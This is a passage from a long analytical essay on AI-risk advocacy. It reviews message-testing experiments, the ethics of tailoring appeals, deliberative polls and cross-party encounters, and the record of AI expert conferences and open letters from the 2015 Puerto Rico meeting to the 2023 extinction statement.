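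The form of the endorsement may matter too. Bolsen, Druckman and Cook (2014), in *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, asked Americans about an energy law. When people heard that both parties supported the law, they still judged it largely out of party loyalty. This bias faded when they heard that some members of each party supported it. Perhaps people take full agreement between the parties as an instruction from their own side, and look at the law itself when only some members support it.

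AI campaigners are far more likely to get the second kind of endorsement. A bill sponsored by Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has supporters in both parties, but neither party as a whole backs it. That may be enough as long as Trump says nothing about the bill, but these experiments didn't test what happens when a president attacks the coalition.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

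Many AI ethics advocates say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Most participants were American, but half of the 3,000 in the second experiment were British. Some people read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how far AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

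The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings. A result is "statistically clear" if it remained significant after correcting for the large number of comparisons.

| Rating | Scale | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (clear) | not measured | +0.25 (clear) |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 10 | not measured | not measured | +0.31 |
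| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (clear) | not measured | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 10 | not measured | not measured | +0.14 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines made people take existential risk somewhat more seriously. They did not consistently make people take present harms less seriously, and the only clear effect there was an increase. The 0.42-point fall in the second study is what critics of extinction warnings would predict, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction, but the larger third study didn't reproduce it. People rated present harms as more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

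Hoes and Gilardi studied the public, while many critics are more concerned about governments and funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI systems as human, notes that the result doesn't settle the question for those groups. An agency with 20 inspectors has to choose what they inspect, while a voter can easily worry about two things at once. Hoes and Gilardi also report no follow-up, so the effect of the headlines may have disappeared by the next day.

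### The case for leading with concrete harms

Even if extinction warnings don't distract people, they may fail to get anyone to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case that campaigners should lead with harms people can picture in their own lives. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers that resemble nothing in their experience. But any parent can imagine a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through years of extinction warnings, then rose in August 2025 when news of such a suicide spread.

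They also tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition, and repeated this 15 times. Messages on jobs did best on average, followed by those on children, which did well however the researchers worded them. Messages on existential risk came last. Those on weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mostly because of their appeal to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

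Trippenbach and colleagues have a stake in this result. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes as marketing veterans who now focus on AI safety. Another works for Blue State, an agency with roots in Democratic campaigns. They want the public to demand AI regulation, and their organisations could gain work from a change of strategy. But they take existential risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want messages on that theme to do badly.

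The test only compares messages with each other, so someone who picks a message as the least motivating of four may still find it motivating. No group went without a message, so the researchers can't say whether any of the 18 would increase the number of people who act. The paper's opening summary also slightly overstates the results when it calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme in all demographic groups, since it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

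Seismic had reached a similar conclusion in June 2025 from a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. 60% worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, while existential risk ranked lowest among concerns about AI. A ranking of worries is weaker evidence than a message test, though, because people can worry about losing a job and think the remedy is to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues heard this in their focus groups, where people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected them with politics.

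Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, published stronger evidence in March 2026. In a trial, it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On its index of willingness, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Social Change Lab wants to help AI campaigners mobilise people, and its funders include the Climate Emergency Fund. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a request on Manifund for funding for this kind of research, the organisation warned that messages that work in a controlled test may fail to mobilise people in practice.

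In the British study, the environment was the theme that best moved people to act, but it is also the AI concern on which American Democrats and Republicans differ most. An American campaign built on it could draw large protests and still lose the Republican senators it needs. Children and jobs look safer for a cross-party campaign, because majorities or near-majorities of both parties already worry about AI's effects on them.

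The psychological part of the case is less secure. The idea that people defend themselves against reminders of death comes from terror management theory. In 2022, the Many Labs 4 project repeated a classic experiment from that theory in 21 laboratories and found no effect. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they lack direct evidence that any of these mechanisms operates with AI.

A simpler explanation for the low ranking of extinction is that people think it unlikely. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants considered preventing extinction a priority for society and wanted to spend much more on it. But the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and participants thought the chance would have to be several times higher before prevention became the top priority. If this explanation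 is right, campaigners can talk about extinction, but they have to persuade people that it is likely enough to deserve attention, and five headlines may be too few for that.

An evening's discussion may be enough to change some people's estimates of AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard. Among audience members who answered the survey, the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded development of advanced AI rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. This was not a randomised experiment, and an audience that starts at 50% is very different from the American public. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that people stop listening when someone mentions extinction.

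Campaigners could also make a distant danger feel personal. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested a system that uses AI to help people write a story about how a policy risk might affect their own lives, and found that it made distant risks feel closer. But each experiment compared the system with only one ready-made story, and none measured whether the effect lasted. Opponents could also easily criticize a campaign that used AI to help make people afraid of AI.

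One argument for messages about concrete harms is that they could produce policies that also help with catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and suicide will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. They admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would do little about catastrophic risks.

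### One proposal for three audiences

Suppose a bill says that companies must test their most capable AI models before release, to find out whether they can help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and whether they resist human control. The companies must report the results to a federal office. A campaigner could argue for it in these ways:

| Audience | Argument |
|---|---|
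| Conservative | People who build something powerful have a duty to the families and towns that will live with it. We expect a builder to check a bridge before the first car crosses. AI companies should check their most powerful models too, and answer honestly for what they find. |
| Progressive | A few very rich companies now take risks on behalf of everyone else. If someone uses an AI model to shut down a hospital, patients and nurses will suffer before any shareholder does. The public has a right to make companies look for that danger first. |
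| National security | A terrorist or a hostile government may try to turn an American AI model against Americans. Washington should learn what a model can do before its enemies find out. |

The rows present the same bill and the same facts about it, and differ only in the reason for caring. A listener could accept all three reasons without contradiction.

Campaigners who tailor a message to its audience can easily end up misleading people. A conservative audience might like the claim that the bill will protect children from companion chatbots, but the bill doesn't cover many of these chatbots. Progressives might like to hear that companies must test for bias, which the bill doesn't mention. If it did require such tests, a campaigner would be tempted to leave them out when speaking to conservatives. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans for *What do people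 expect from Artificial Intelligence?* and found more support for safety and accuracy than for efforts to reduce bias. A campaigner can fairly leave bias out of a summary because it matters little to the audience, but leaving it out because the audience would object is deceptive.

### Does tailoring mislead people?

Some people object to tailoring messages to an audience even when every statement is true. If a group fears that AI will wipe out humanity but talks in public only about jobs and children, its audience can't judge the argument that drives the campaign. It also can't see what it may be asked to support next, such as a ban on superintelligence that many of them would reject.

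Parts of the movement have given critics grounds for suspicion. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that AI safety groups pay popular video-makers to talk about AI, and that the videos don't always mention the direst forecasts. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, already blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. A church group might well leave the coalition if it learned its allies' worst fears from Sacks rather than from the allies themselves.

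Defenders of tailoring can reply that coalition members don't have to repeat each other's reasons. A union that supports safety tests to protect nurses isn't hiding anything if it doesn't mention extinction. Safety advocates may also sincerely care about jobs and children, and Trippenbach and colleagues made their strategy public.

This reply works for the union, which gives its own reason, but less well for a safety organisation that presents child protection as its main purpose when it isn't. Such an organisation could solve most of the problem by adding, "We also fear that future AI could escape human control, but you don't have to agree with us about that to want these tests." A campaigner should also be willing to let all three audiences read all three versions, since somebody will probably post them side by side.

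Speaking candidly about extinction may do less harm than campaigners fear. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people who read about extinction still worried about present harms. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety group Palisade Research, told a gathering of video-makers in Berkeley that he tells strangers he thinks we might all die, and that they usually want to hear more. However, strangers met in a bar are a friendly audience. An experiment could easily settle whether mentioning extinction reduces support for a bill, by including a sentence about it in half of the messages.

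### What survey experiments leave out

A survey experiment usually gives people one message and measures their reaction a few minutes later. Outside surveys, a message competes with everything else people hear that month. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a trial that tried to make the message itself more realistic by using 100 real news articles about disruptive protests in Britain. Each of 2,573 people read one article, while another 649 read none. Reading an article made the environment more prominent in people's minds. But someone who follows the news might read 30 such articles in a year, and a trial of one article per person can't show whether the effects would add up or whether people would get bored.

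Opponents of AI regulation also respond with their own arguments, usually that stricter rules would let China win. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman found that when people heard equally strong arguments on both sides of an issue, the effects tended to cancel out and people fell back on their existing values. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most American voters still preferred stricter rules when the question mentioned the risk of falling behind China, and that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. However, Change Research mostly works for Democratic and progressive clients, and its respondents read one line about China in a survey rather than seeing the warning in adverts for six weeks.

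Adverts in real elections persuade few people. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) combined 59 experiments on 49 presidential campaign adverts, with about 34,000 participants. On average, an advert changed people's opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the effect varied little with the message, its sponsor or the viewer's party. Most viewers already had firm opinions about the candidates, but AI policy is newer to them, so campaigns such as the "Protect What's Human" advertisements may persuade more people now than they will after the parties have divided.

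Researchers can test messages inside real campaigns. In *Tell don't ask* (2026), Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters worked with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion to compare appeals among more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. In *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (2017), Broockman and Butler persuaded American state legislators to write to constituents about their own positions on various issues. In later phone surveys, many constituents had moved towards their legislator's position, even if the letter had given hardly any reasons for it. A Republican legislator who supports safety tests for AI could run the same experiment for little more than the cost of postage.

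## Experiments in which political opponents discuss an issue

Political opponents who meet can question each other and argue back, which people reading a message in a survey can't do. Organisers of such meetings think that opponents who talk under good conditions will agree on something, or at least distrust each other less. Researchers have tested this mostly on ordinary citizens. The best-known method is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in the late 1980s.

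### How a deliberative poll works

Before sharing any material, the organisers survey a random sample of the public. An advisory committee of people with different views checks the briefing papers for accuracy and balance. The participants then meet, usually for a long weekend, in randomly assigned small groups. A moderator takes each group through the arguments for and against every proposal. Each group also agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another, and the experts answer in front of everyone. At the end, participants fill in the original questionnaire again in private. Ideally, a control group fills in the questionnaire both times without attending.

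Fishkin's groups don't vote or have to reach a conclusion. In a citizens' assembly, by contrast, a roughly random group of citizens makes joint recommendations at the end. Fishkin avoids joint recommendations because people may go along with the majority in the room. Cass Sunstein, whose work on incompletely theorised agreements inspired some AI coalition-builders, has argued that discussion often makes groups more extreme, because members hear mostly one side's arguments and want to fit in. Balanced papers and private answers are meant to prevent both effects.

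### America in One Room

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports a deliberative poll called "America in One Room". In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 stayed at home. The questionnaire covered 47 proposals, and the researchers classed 26 of them as extremely polarised. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats had started at one end of a scale from 0 to 10 and at least 15% of Republicans at the other, and most of the others in each party who had an opinion leaned towards their party's end.

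The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, while the control group barely changed. The table shows the percentage of each party in favour of each of three proposals before and after the weekend.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep protecting immigrants whose parents brought them to the country illegally as children | 89% → 95% | 36% → 61% | 53 → 34 |
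| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 66% → 88% | 23% → 62% | 43 → 26 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 62% → 21% | 15% → 5% | 47 → 16 |

People seldom met in the middle. Republicans moved more than Democrats on immigration, and Democrats moved more on the economy, often after considering what a proposal would cost. On the bonds, the parties came together by rejecting the idea. AI safety advocates therefore can't assume that discussion would lead both parties to support strict rules, since it might convince both that the rules cost too much.

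Some gaps between the parties' average scores grew slightly instead of narrowing. The gap on a Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in renewable energy, grew from 4.6 points to 5.0. The gap on expanding oil and gas production also grew.

Participants also warmed to the other party. On the usual 0-to-100 scale of warmth, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Those who had given the most extreme answers beforehand warmed the most, perhaps partly because their ratings had started so low. These are large changes for one weekend, although both ratings remained well below the midpoint of 50.

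### What remained a year later

Most of these changes didn't last. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports a second survey of both groups in July 2020, ten months after the weekend. Participants' policy views had largely returned to where they started, and the remaining change disappeared in the comparison with the control group. Their feelings towards the other party had cooled again too. The bitter presidential campaign then under way made this a hard test, but a coalition on AI would face campaigns as well.

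In a later deliberative poll on election rules, Republican support for online voter registration rose from 30% to 48% over the weekend and had fallen to 38% three months later. So changes in opinion may take some months to fade.

Fishkin and colleagues reply that a deliberative poll is meant to show what the public thinks just after considering an issue carefully, and that later forgetting doesn't make the advice worse. This is a fair defence of deliberative polls as a way to consult the public, but it doesn't much help coalition-builders, who need allies to hold the same view when Congress votes, perhaps a year after the meeting.

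Some effects on political engagement did last. Participants followed the 2020 campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their opinions were worth hearing. They also favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group. The researchers could explain only a little of this surprisingly large difference. Changes in policy views over the weekend accounted for about a 2 percentage point increase in the chance of voting for Biden. People who give up a weekend to talk politics may also differ from people who only fill in surveys, although the two groups had looked similar on most measures at the start. The researchers stress that the other party could benefit in another election. Even so, a Republican leader who heard about this result might be reluctant to take part in a similar event.

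### Shorter encounters

Short online exercises, like meetings, can reduce dislike between the parties. Voelkel, Stagnaro and Chu report a much larger experiment, the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. They invited academics and campaigners to propose exercises, received 252 ideas and tested 25 on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans. Of these exercises, 23 reduced hostility to the other party. The average reduction was 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the largest was 10.5.

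The most effective exercise was a video of pairs of British people who got on well despite their political disagreements. Viewers warmed to their own political opponents without meeting any. One of the least effective was a video that presented the super-rich as the common enemy of most Democrats and Republicans. Some progressives hope to unite people against technology billionaires in a similar way. That might still win support for a law, but it probably won't make the two parties' voters like each other.

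In another exercise, which comes closer to what a cross-party meeting produces, participants watched an advert in which Utah's 2020 Democratic and Republican candidates for governor appeared together and promised to accept the election result. It reduced hostility less than most exercises did, but it was one of the few that reduced support for political violence and undemocratic practices. Perhaps leaders who appear together influence people mainly on the subject they talk about. However, the candidates were defending rules that most Americans already accept, which is easier than defending a new law.

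Voelkel and colleagues wanted to find out which approaches work best, and didn't expect one short exercise to have large and lasting effects. People in their study who did none of the exercises scored an average of only 21 out of 100 on a measure of opposition to bipartisan cooperation. If voters mostly don't mind politicians working together, changing voters' feelings may not be the most urgent task.

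Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, suggest why some conversations help more than others. They expected people's feelings to change most when the other person didn't fit a party stereotype. They had 1,983 American adults discuss a political issue with an AI chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. The comparison group talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them.

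A chatbot from the other party that agreed with the participant reduced affective polarisation by 5.3 points, mostly because people felt warmer towards that party. A chatbot from the participant's own party that disagreed with them reduced it by 3.1 points, but mostly because people felt colder towards their own side. Neither changed what people thought about the issue. In a follow-up survey at least four weeks later, all but one of the effects on polarisation had disappeared. Participants also enjoyed these conversations less than the comparison group enjoyed theirs, and were less willing to have more of them.

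People may react differently to a person than to a chatbot, but an experiment with human pairs supports the same conclusion. For *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations* (2022), Erik Santoro and David Broockman arranged video calls between Democrats and Republicans. Pairs who described their perfect day to each other felt much warmer towards the other party afterwards, although the effect had faded three months later. Pairs who discussed their political disagreements showed no such change.

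These results fit the strategy of starting with shared demands. A Republican pastor who finds that a Democratic union leader also wants AI companies to test their models has learned something unexpected. But agreement is only surprising to people who expected disagreement, and many Americans don't yet know where the parties stand on AI. Such conversations might therefore change feelings more after the parties have divided over AI, though it would then be harder to get anyone to attend.

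### Public deliberation on AI

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation has produced the nearest thing to a national deliberation on AI with results by party. Respondents read a short briefing, judge arguments for and against each proposal, and then say what they would recommend. This is more demanding than an ordinary poll, but they do it alone and online. Fishkin and colleagues note that when researchers have tested the parts of a deliberative poll separately, people who only received information changed their minds little or not at all. If that applies here, most of the agreement in the Maryland results probably existed before respondents read the arguments.

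Nobody seems to have published a deliberative poll on AI risk that compares Republicans with Democrats, although some groups of citizens have discussed AI face to face or by video. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University brought together more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to consider how chatbots should behave, but the main results compare countries. In 2024 a panel of 60 randomly chosen Belgians spent three weekends discussing AI policy.

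Such a poll might not bring the parties closer. In America in One Room, the parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that weren't extremely polarised. Republicans and Democrats already give similar answers about testing AI models, so there is little gap to close. The poll would be more useful for finding out whether support in both parties holds up once people have heard what the rules would cost and how China might benefit. Opponents of regulation have as much reason as supporters to want to know this.

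These discussions needn't be expensive. Stanford has built an online platform with an automated moderator, and Fishkin and colleagues report that up to 1,000 people in 104 small groups have used it at once. Some participants might reasonably object to software moderating a discussion about AI.

### Why leaders may behave differently

Citizens chosen at random for a deliberative poll record their views on a private form, but a union president who changes his mind has to explain it to his members. Suppose they spent two years campaigning for state AI rules, and he decides over a weekend that he could accept a federal law that pre-empts those rules, provided it makes companies test their models. He may lose his next election. A pastor could similarly lose donors. Elected politicians have even less freedom. As Fishkin and colleagues point out, party leaders put pressure on them in Congress and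 activists threaten them with primary challenges, so they usually care more about winning elections than about who has the better argument.

Organisers also invite leaders they think might agree, so a joint statement at the end does not show that the meeting changed anyone's mind. Organisers could check by giving participants a private questionnaire before and after the meeting. If they had more suitable candidates than places, they could also draw lots for the places and later compare what the invited and uninvited candidates said and did in public.

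In *Estimating the Causal Effects of Social Interaction with Endogenous Networks* (2012), Jon Rogowski and Betsy Sinclair used the lottery that decides the order in which new members of the House choose their offices to test whether members with nearby offices vote alike or co-sponsor each other's bills. They found no sign of either. But having nearby offices is much weaker contact than a weekend of discussion, which the House has also tried. In March 1997 more than 200 members went on a retreat in Hershey, Pennsylvania, to improve relations between the parties. In December 1998 the House impeached President Bill Clinton almost entirely along party lines. Relations might have been worse without the retreat, but any improvement evidently didn't last through a serious partisan fight.

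Ireland is a more hopeful example. Its Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014 seated 33 politicians with 66 randomly chosen citizens. It recommended legalising same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved this in a 2015 referendum. However, Irish politicians could leave the final decision to voters, and the United States has no national referendums.

Unlike random citizens, leaders can commit an organisation in writing. A union that has signed a statement would be embarrassed to withdraw, even if its president no longer feels any warmth towards the evangelicals who also signed it. The rapid fading of feelings in these experiments therefore matters less for a leaders' meeting, as long as the leaders agree on something specific enough to hold them to.

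### How a meeting could affect the public

The people who attend these meetings are far too few to change national opinion themselves. The public would notice a meeting between leaders mainly through what the leaders said afterwards, in party cues and joint endorsements like those researchers have tested in message experiments.

The direct effect on public opinion would probably be small. Suppose a union and a group of churches make a joint appeal for safety tests that reaches 10 million voters. If it won over 3 in every 100 of them, about as many as the better messages in the large climate experiment did, that would be 300,000 people, or about 0.2% of registered voters, which is too small a change for a national poll to detect.

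A meeting could have more effect through members of Congress, because even a bill that every Senate Democrat supports will need some Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. If most Republicans in a religious state already want safety tests, public opinion there doesn't need to change, but their senator needs some assurance that voting for the tests won't provoke a primary challenge. Well-known pastors can give that assurance by defending the vote in public.

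Privacy helps leaders speak frankly, but it limits what the public gets from a meeting. The British video worked because viewers could watch people discover that they liked each other. A statement with a list of names shows the public much less about how the leaders got along. Organisers could film part of the meeting, but leaders who know their members will be watching may say only what those members want to hear.

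## Expert conferences and open letters, 2015 to 2025

Researchers and AI companies tried to agree about AI risk among themselves before anyone invited pastors and union leaders to discuss it. In 2015 they had little reason to worry about party politics, but many computer scientists thought of superintelligence as science fiction, and some who took it seriously kept quiet to protect their careers.

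### Puerto Rico, 2015

In January 2015 the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues brought AI researchers, company founders, economists, lawyers and philosophers to San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a long weekend conference. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organising committee included all three founders of DeepMind, an AI company Google had bought a year earlier, and researchers from Google and Microsoft. Having AI developers among the organisers probably made other developers less likely to see the event as an attack on their work.

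The first morning had one talk each on law, economics, human-level AI and the long-term future. Superintelligence got its own session only late on the second full day. On both days, participants had more than two hours after lunch for small groups and free time on the beach. The organisers didn't let journalists in and used the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. They didn't announce the conference until it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

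Afterwards the institute published an open letter calling for research on how to make AI reliable and beneficial. It had more than 70 early signatories, including DeepMind's founders, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which had helped to fund the conference. As Brustein (2023) points out in *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, the letter was mostly cheerful. It even raised the possibility of ending disease and poverty. It was also easy to sign, because signing cost companies nothing and many of the researchers could hope for grants. Elon Musk, who had attended the conference, soon gave $10 million for this research.

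The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) works on how to control superintelligent AI. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) presents the San Juan conference as a turning point. Its writer had expected objections there but found "a rapidly-formed consensus" that the subject deserved serious work. But MIRI published this account the day before it opened a fundraiser, and it had received $300,000 of Musk's money.

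Musk's donation and the signatures are easier to check than the mood at the conference, but they don't show that the conference caused the change. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out six months earlier, and Musk was already warning about AI in public, so he might have paid for the research anyway. Nobody can observe what these people would have done in 2015 without the Puerto Rico conference, and the same problem affects every claim about what a meeting achieved.

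### The Asilomar principles

The institute held a larger conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, California, where biologists had agreed in 1975 on limits for genetic engineering. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists the participants, who included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, all then at OpenAI; Demis Hassabis of DeepMind; and Yann LeCun of Facebook. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who study the harm that AI does to workers and minorities, also attended, as did the head of the American Civil Liberties Union.

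The organisers of the Asilomar conference wanted to find out whether the field had a shared vision. Before the conference, they condensed opinions from published reports into a list of principles, surveyed the participants and revised the list. At the conference, small groups discussed the principles and sometimes proposed alternative versions. The organisers then polled all the participants on every version. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) reports that the final list had 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants.

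Under this rule, just over a tenth of the participants could block any principle. This protected minorities, but it also favored wording that people could interpret as they liked. One principle was that, since experts disagree, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who is very pessimistic about AI, took this as a reason to prepare for the most capable systems possible. Dan Weld of the University of Washington also signed, but complained that the principle seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He considered that concern a distraction from job loss and terrorism.

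Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), by a psychiatrist who attended, calls most of the conference's principles "generic platitudes". The psychiatrist's table discussed them calmly, led by a philosopher, but the psychiatrist heard that people at other tables nearly came to blows. He thought the conference had very successfully convinced everyone that everyone else valued alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), whether or not they really did.

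This can be useful when people agree but are afraid to say so. One speaker told of a young researcher who hid his interest in AI safety from his professor, then discovered that the professor was hiding the same interest from everyone else. An anonymous survey could also have revealed that others shared their interest, but neither would have seen respected colleagues applaud.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) cover safety, privacy, shared prosperity and an arms race in autonomous weapons, among other topics. None of them mentions discrimination, a regulator or a penalty for companies that ignore them. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, objected that the principles required explanations only when AI caused harm or helped to decide court cases. He wanted the public to know what every advanced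 AI system was for and how it worked. He also warned that the principles on sharing AI's benefits could mean bare welfare payments for people who lose their jobs, while the owners of large AI systems grow enormously rich. Hibbard had attended the Puerto Rico conference but wasn't invited to Asilomar, and he refused to sign the principles.

The Asilomar AI Principles were general and did not divide the parties. In 2018 California's Democratic-controlled legislature endorsed all 23, with no votes against, in a nonbinding resolution introduced by a Republican, Kevin Kiley.

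### What the companies did later

Hassabis, Sutskever and Musk all signed the Asilomar principles, one of which is that AI developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google rushed to release a rival within months. Both companies could still say they had cut no corners, because the principles don't define corner-cutting.

The companies disagreed openly once California considered a law in 2024. The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans, and let the state sue them over catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta (formerly Facebook) opposed it, although senior people from all three had been at Asilomar. Musk supported it. Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, cautiously approved of it after amendments. The governor, a Democrat,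 vetoed it.

*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry to police itself* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic echoed a call to slow AI development in September 2026. The voluntary pact that technology companies signed at the White House that month is only 308 words, and David Robinson, who had recently left a senior safety post at OpenAI, called it "no substitute for hard law". The Asilomar principles may have influenced decisions inside these companies that outsiders never saw, but nearly ten years after the principles were published, the American government was still relying mainly on the companies' promises.

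### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI companies to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. If companies refused, it wanted governments to impose the pause. It also proposed new regulators, audits and legal liability for harm. Musk signed the letter in the same month that he registered a new AI company. The letter attracted 31,810 signatures, but no leading company announced a pause.

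In May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, none of whom had signed the pause letter. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected scientists in the field, also signed, having just left Google. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the *New York Times* that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message.

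People have fewer reasons to refuse to sign a short letter. Suppose a letter makes five claims, and each one independently puts off a tenth of potential signatories. Then 90% would sign a letter with just one of these claims, but only 59% (0.9 to the power of 5) would sign the full letter. The actual loss would be smaller because the same people often dislike several claims. The pause letter did lose people on both sides. Altman said it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, didn't sign because he thought it asked for far too little.

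Length doesn't explain everything, however. The table compares what each text asked of companies with whether their leaders signed.

| Text | What it asked for | Cost to AI companies | Did heads of the leading companies sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico letter, 2015 | More research on safe and beneficial AI | None | Yes, DeepMind's |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Good conduct in general | Little, without enforcement | Yes, DeepMind's |
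| Pause letter, 2023 | At least six months without training more powerful models | Lost time and perhaps revenue | No (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic) |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction | None specified | Yes, all three |

The heads of these companies signed only when the text would place little burden on them. They again did not sign in October 2025, when the institute asked for a ban on superintelligence in a statement that was also very short. So a legislator can't infer much about support for a law from the signatures on the extinction statement. Its signers agreed on a fear but could still disagree about every step to address it, whereas coalition-builders usually try to get people to agree on a practical step without agreeing on the reasons for it.

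The statement made it harder to dismiss the fear of extinction as one that only outsiders held. That was probably its main purpose, and its brevity helped.

### Why AI ethics researchers objected

The pause letter cited a well-known paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major on the dangers of large language models. The four promptly replied that the letter drew attention to imaginary future minds and away from companies that were already exploiting workers and taking people's data. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose how they built their systems and to be accountable for the results.

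The extinction statement gave critics another reason for suspicion because its signatories included the heads of companies selling the technology. Whittaker, who had been at Asilomar six years earlier, told the *Guardian* that these company heads could pause AI themselves if they wanted to.

*Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay Luke Thorburn worked on before he co-wrote *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, sets out what the AI ethics and AI safety camps say about each other. Ethics researchers complain that safety researchers belittle their expertise and treat discrimination as a minor problem. Some ethicists lost their jobs for criticising companies that now spend heavily on safety research. Ethics researchers also think the safety camp gets too much of the funding, the best students and government attention, although some safety researchers deny this. They say the safety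 camp rarely explains how AI would kill everyone and relies on poor analogies with nuclear weapons. Bender argues that rich people fixate on extinction because it is the one harm from AI likely to reach them.

Safety researchers complain that ethicists dismiss the possibility of uncontrollable AI without a good argument. They object to being called alarmists or cult members, and some ethicists have accused the whole camp of having its roots in racism or eugenics. Safety researchers also say that until recently, colleagues who raised the subject of uncontrollable AI risked mockery and damage to their careers. They worry that solving only today's problems would be futile if AI later became uncontrollable.

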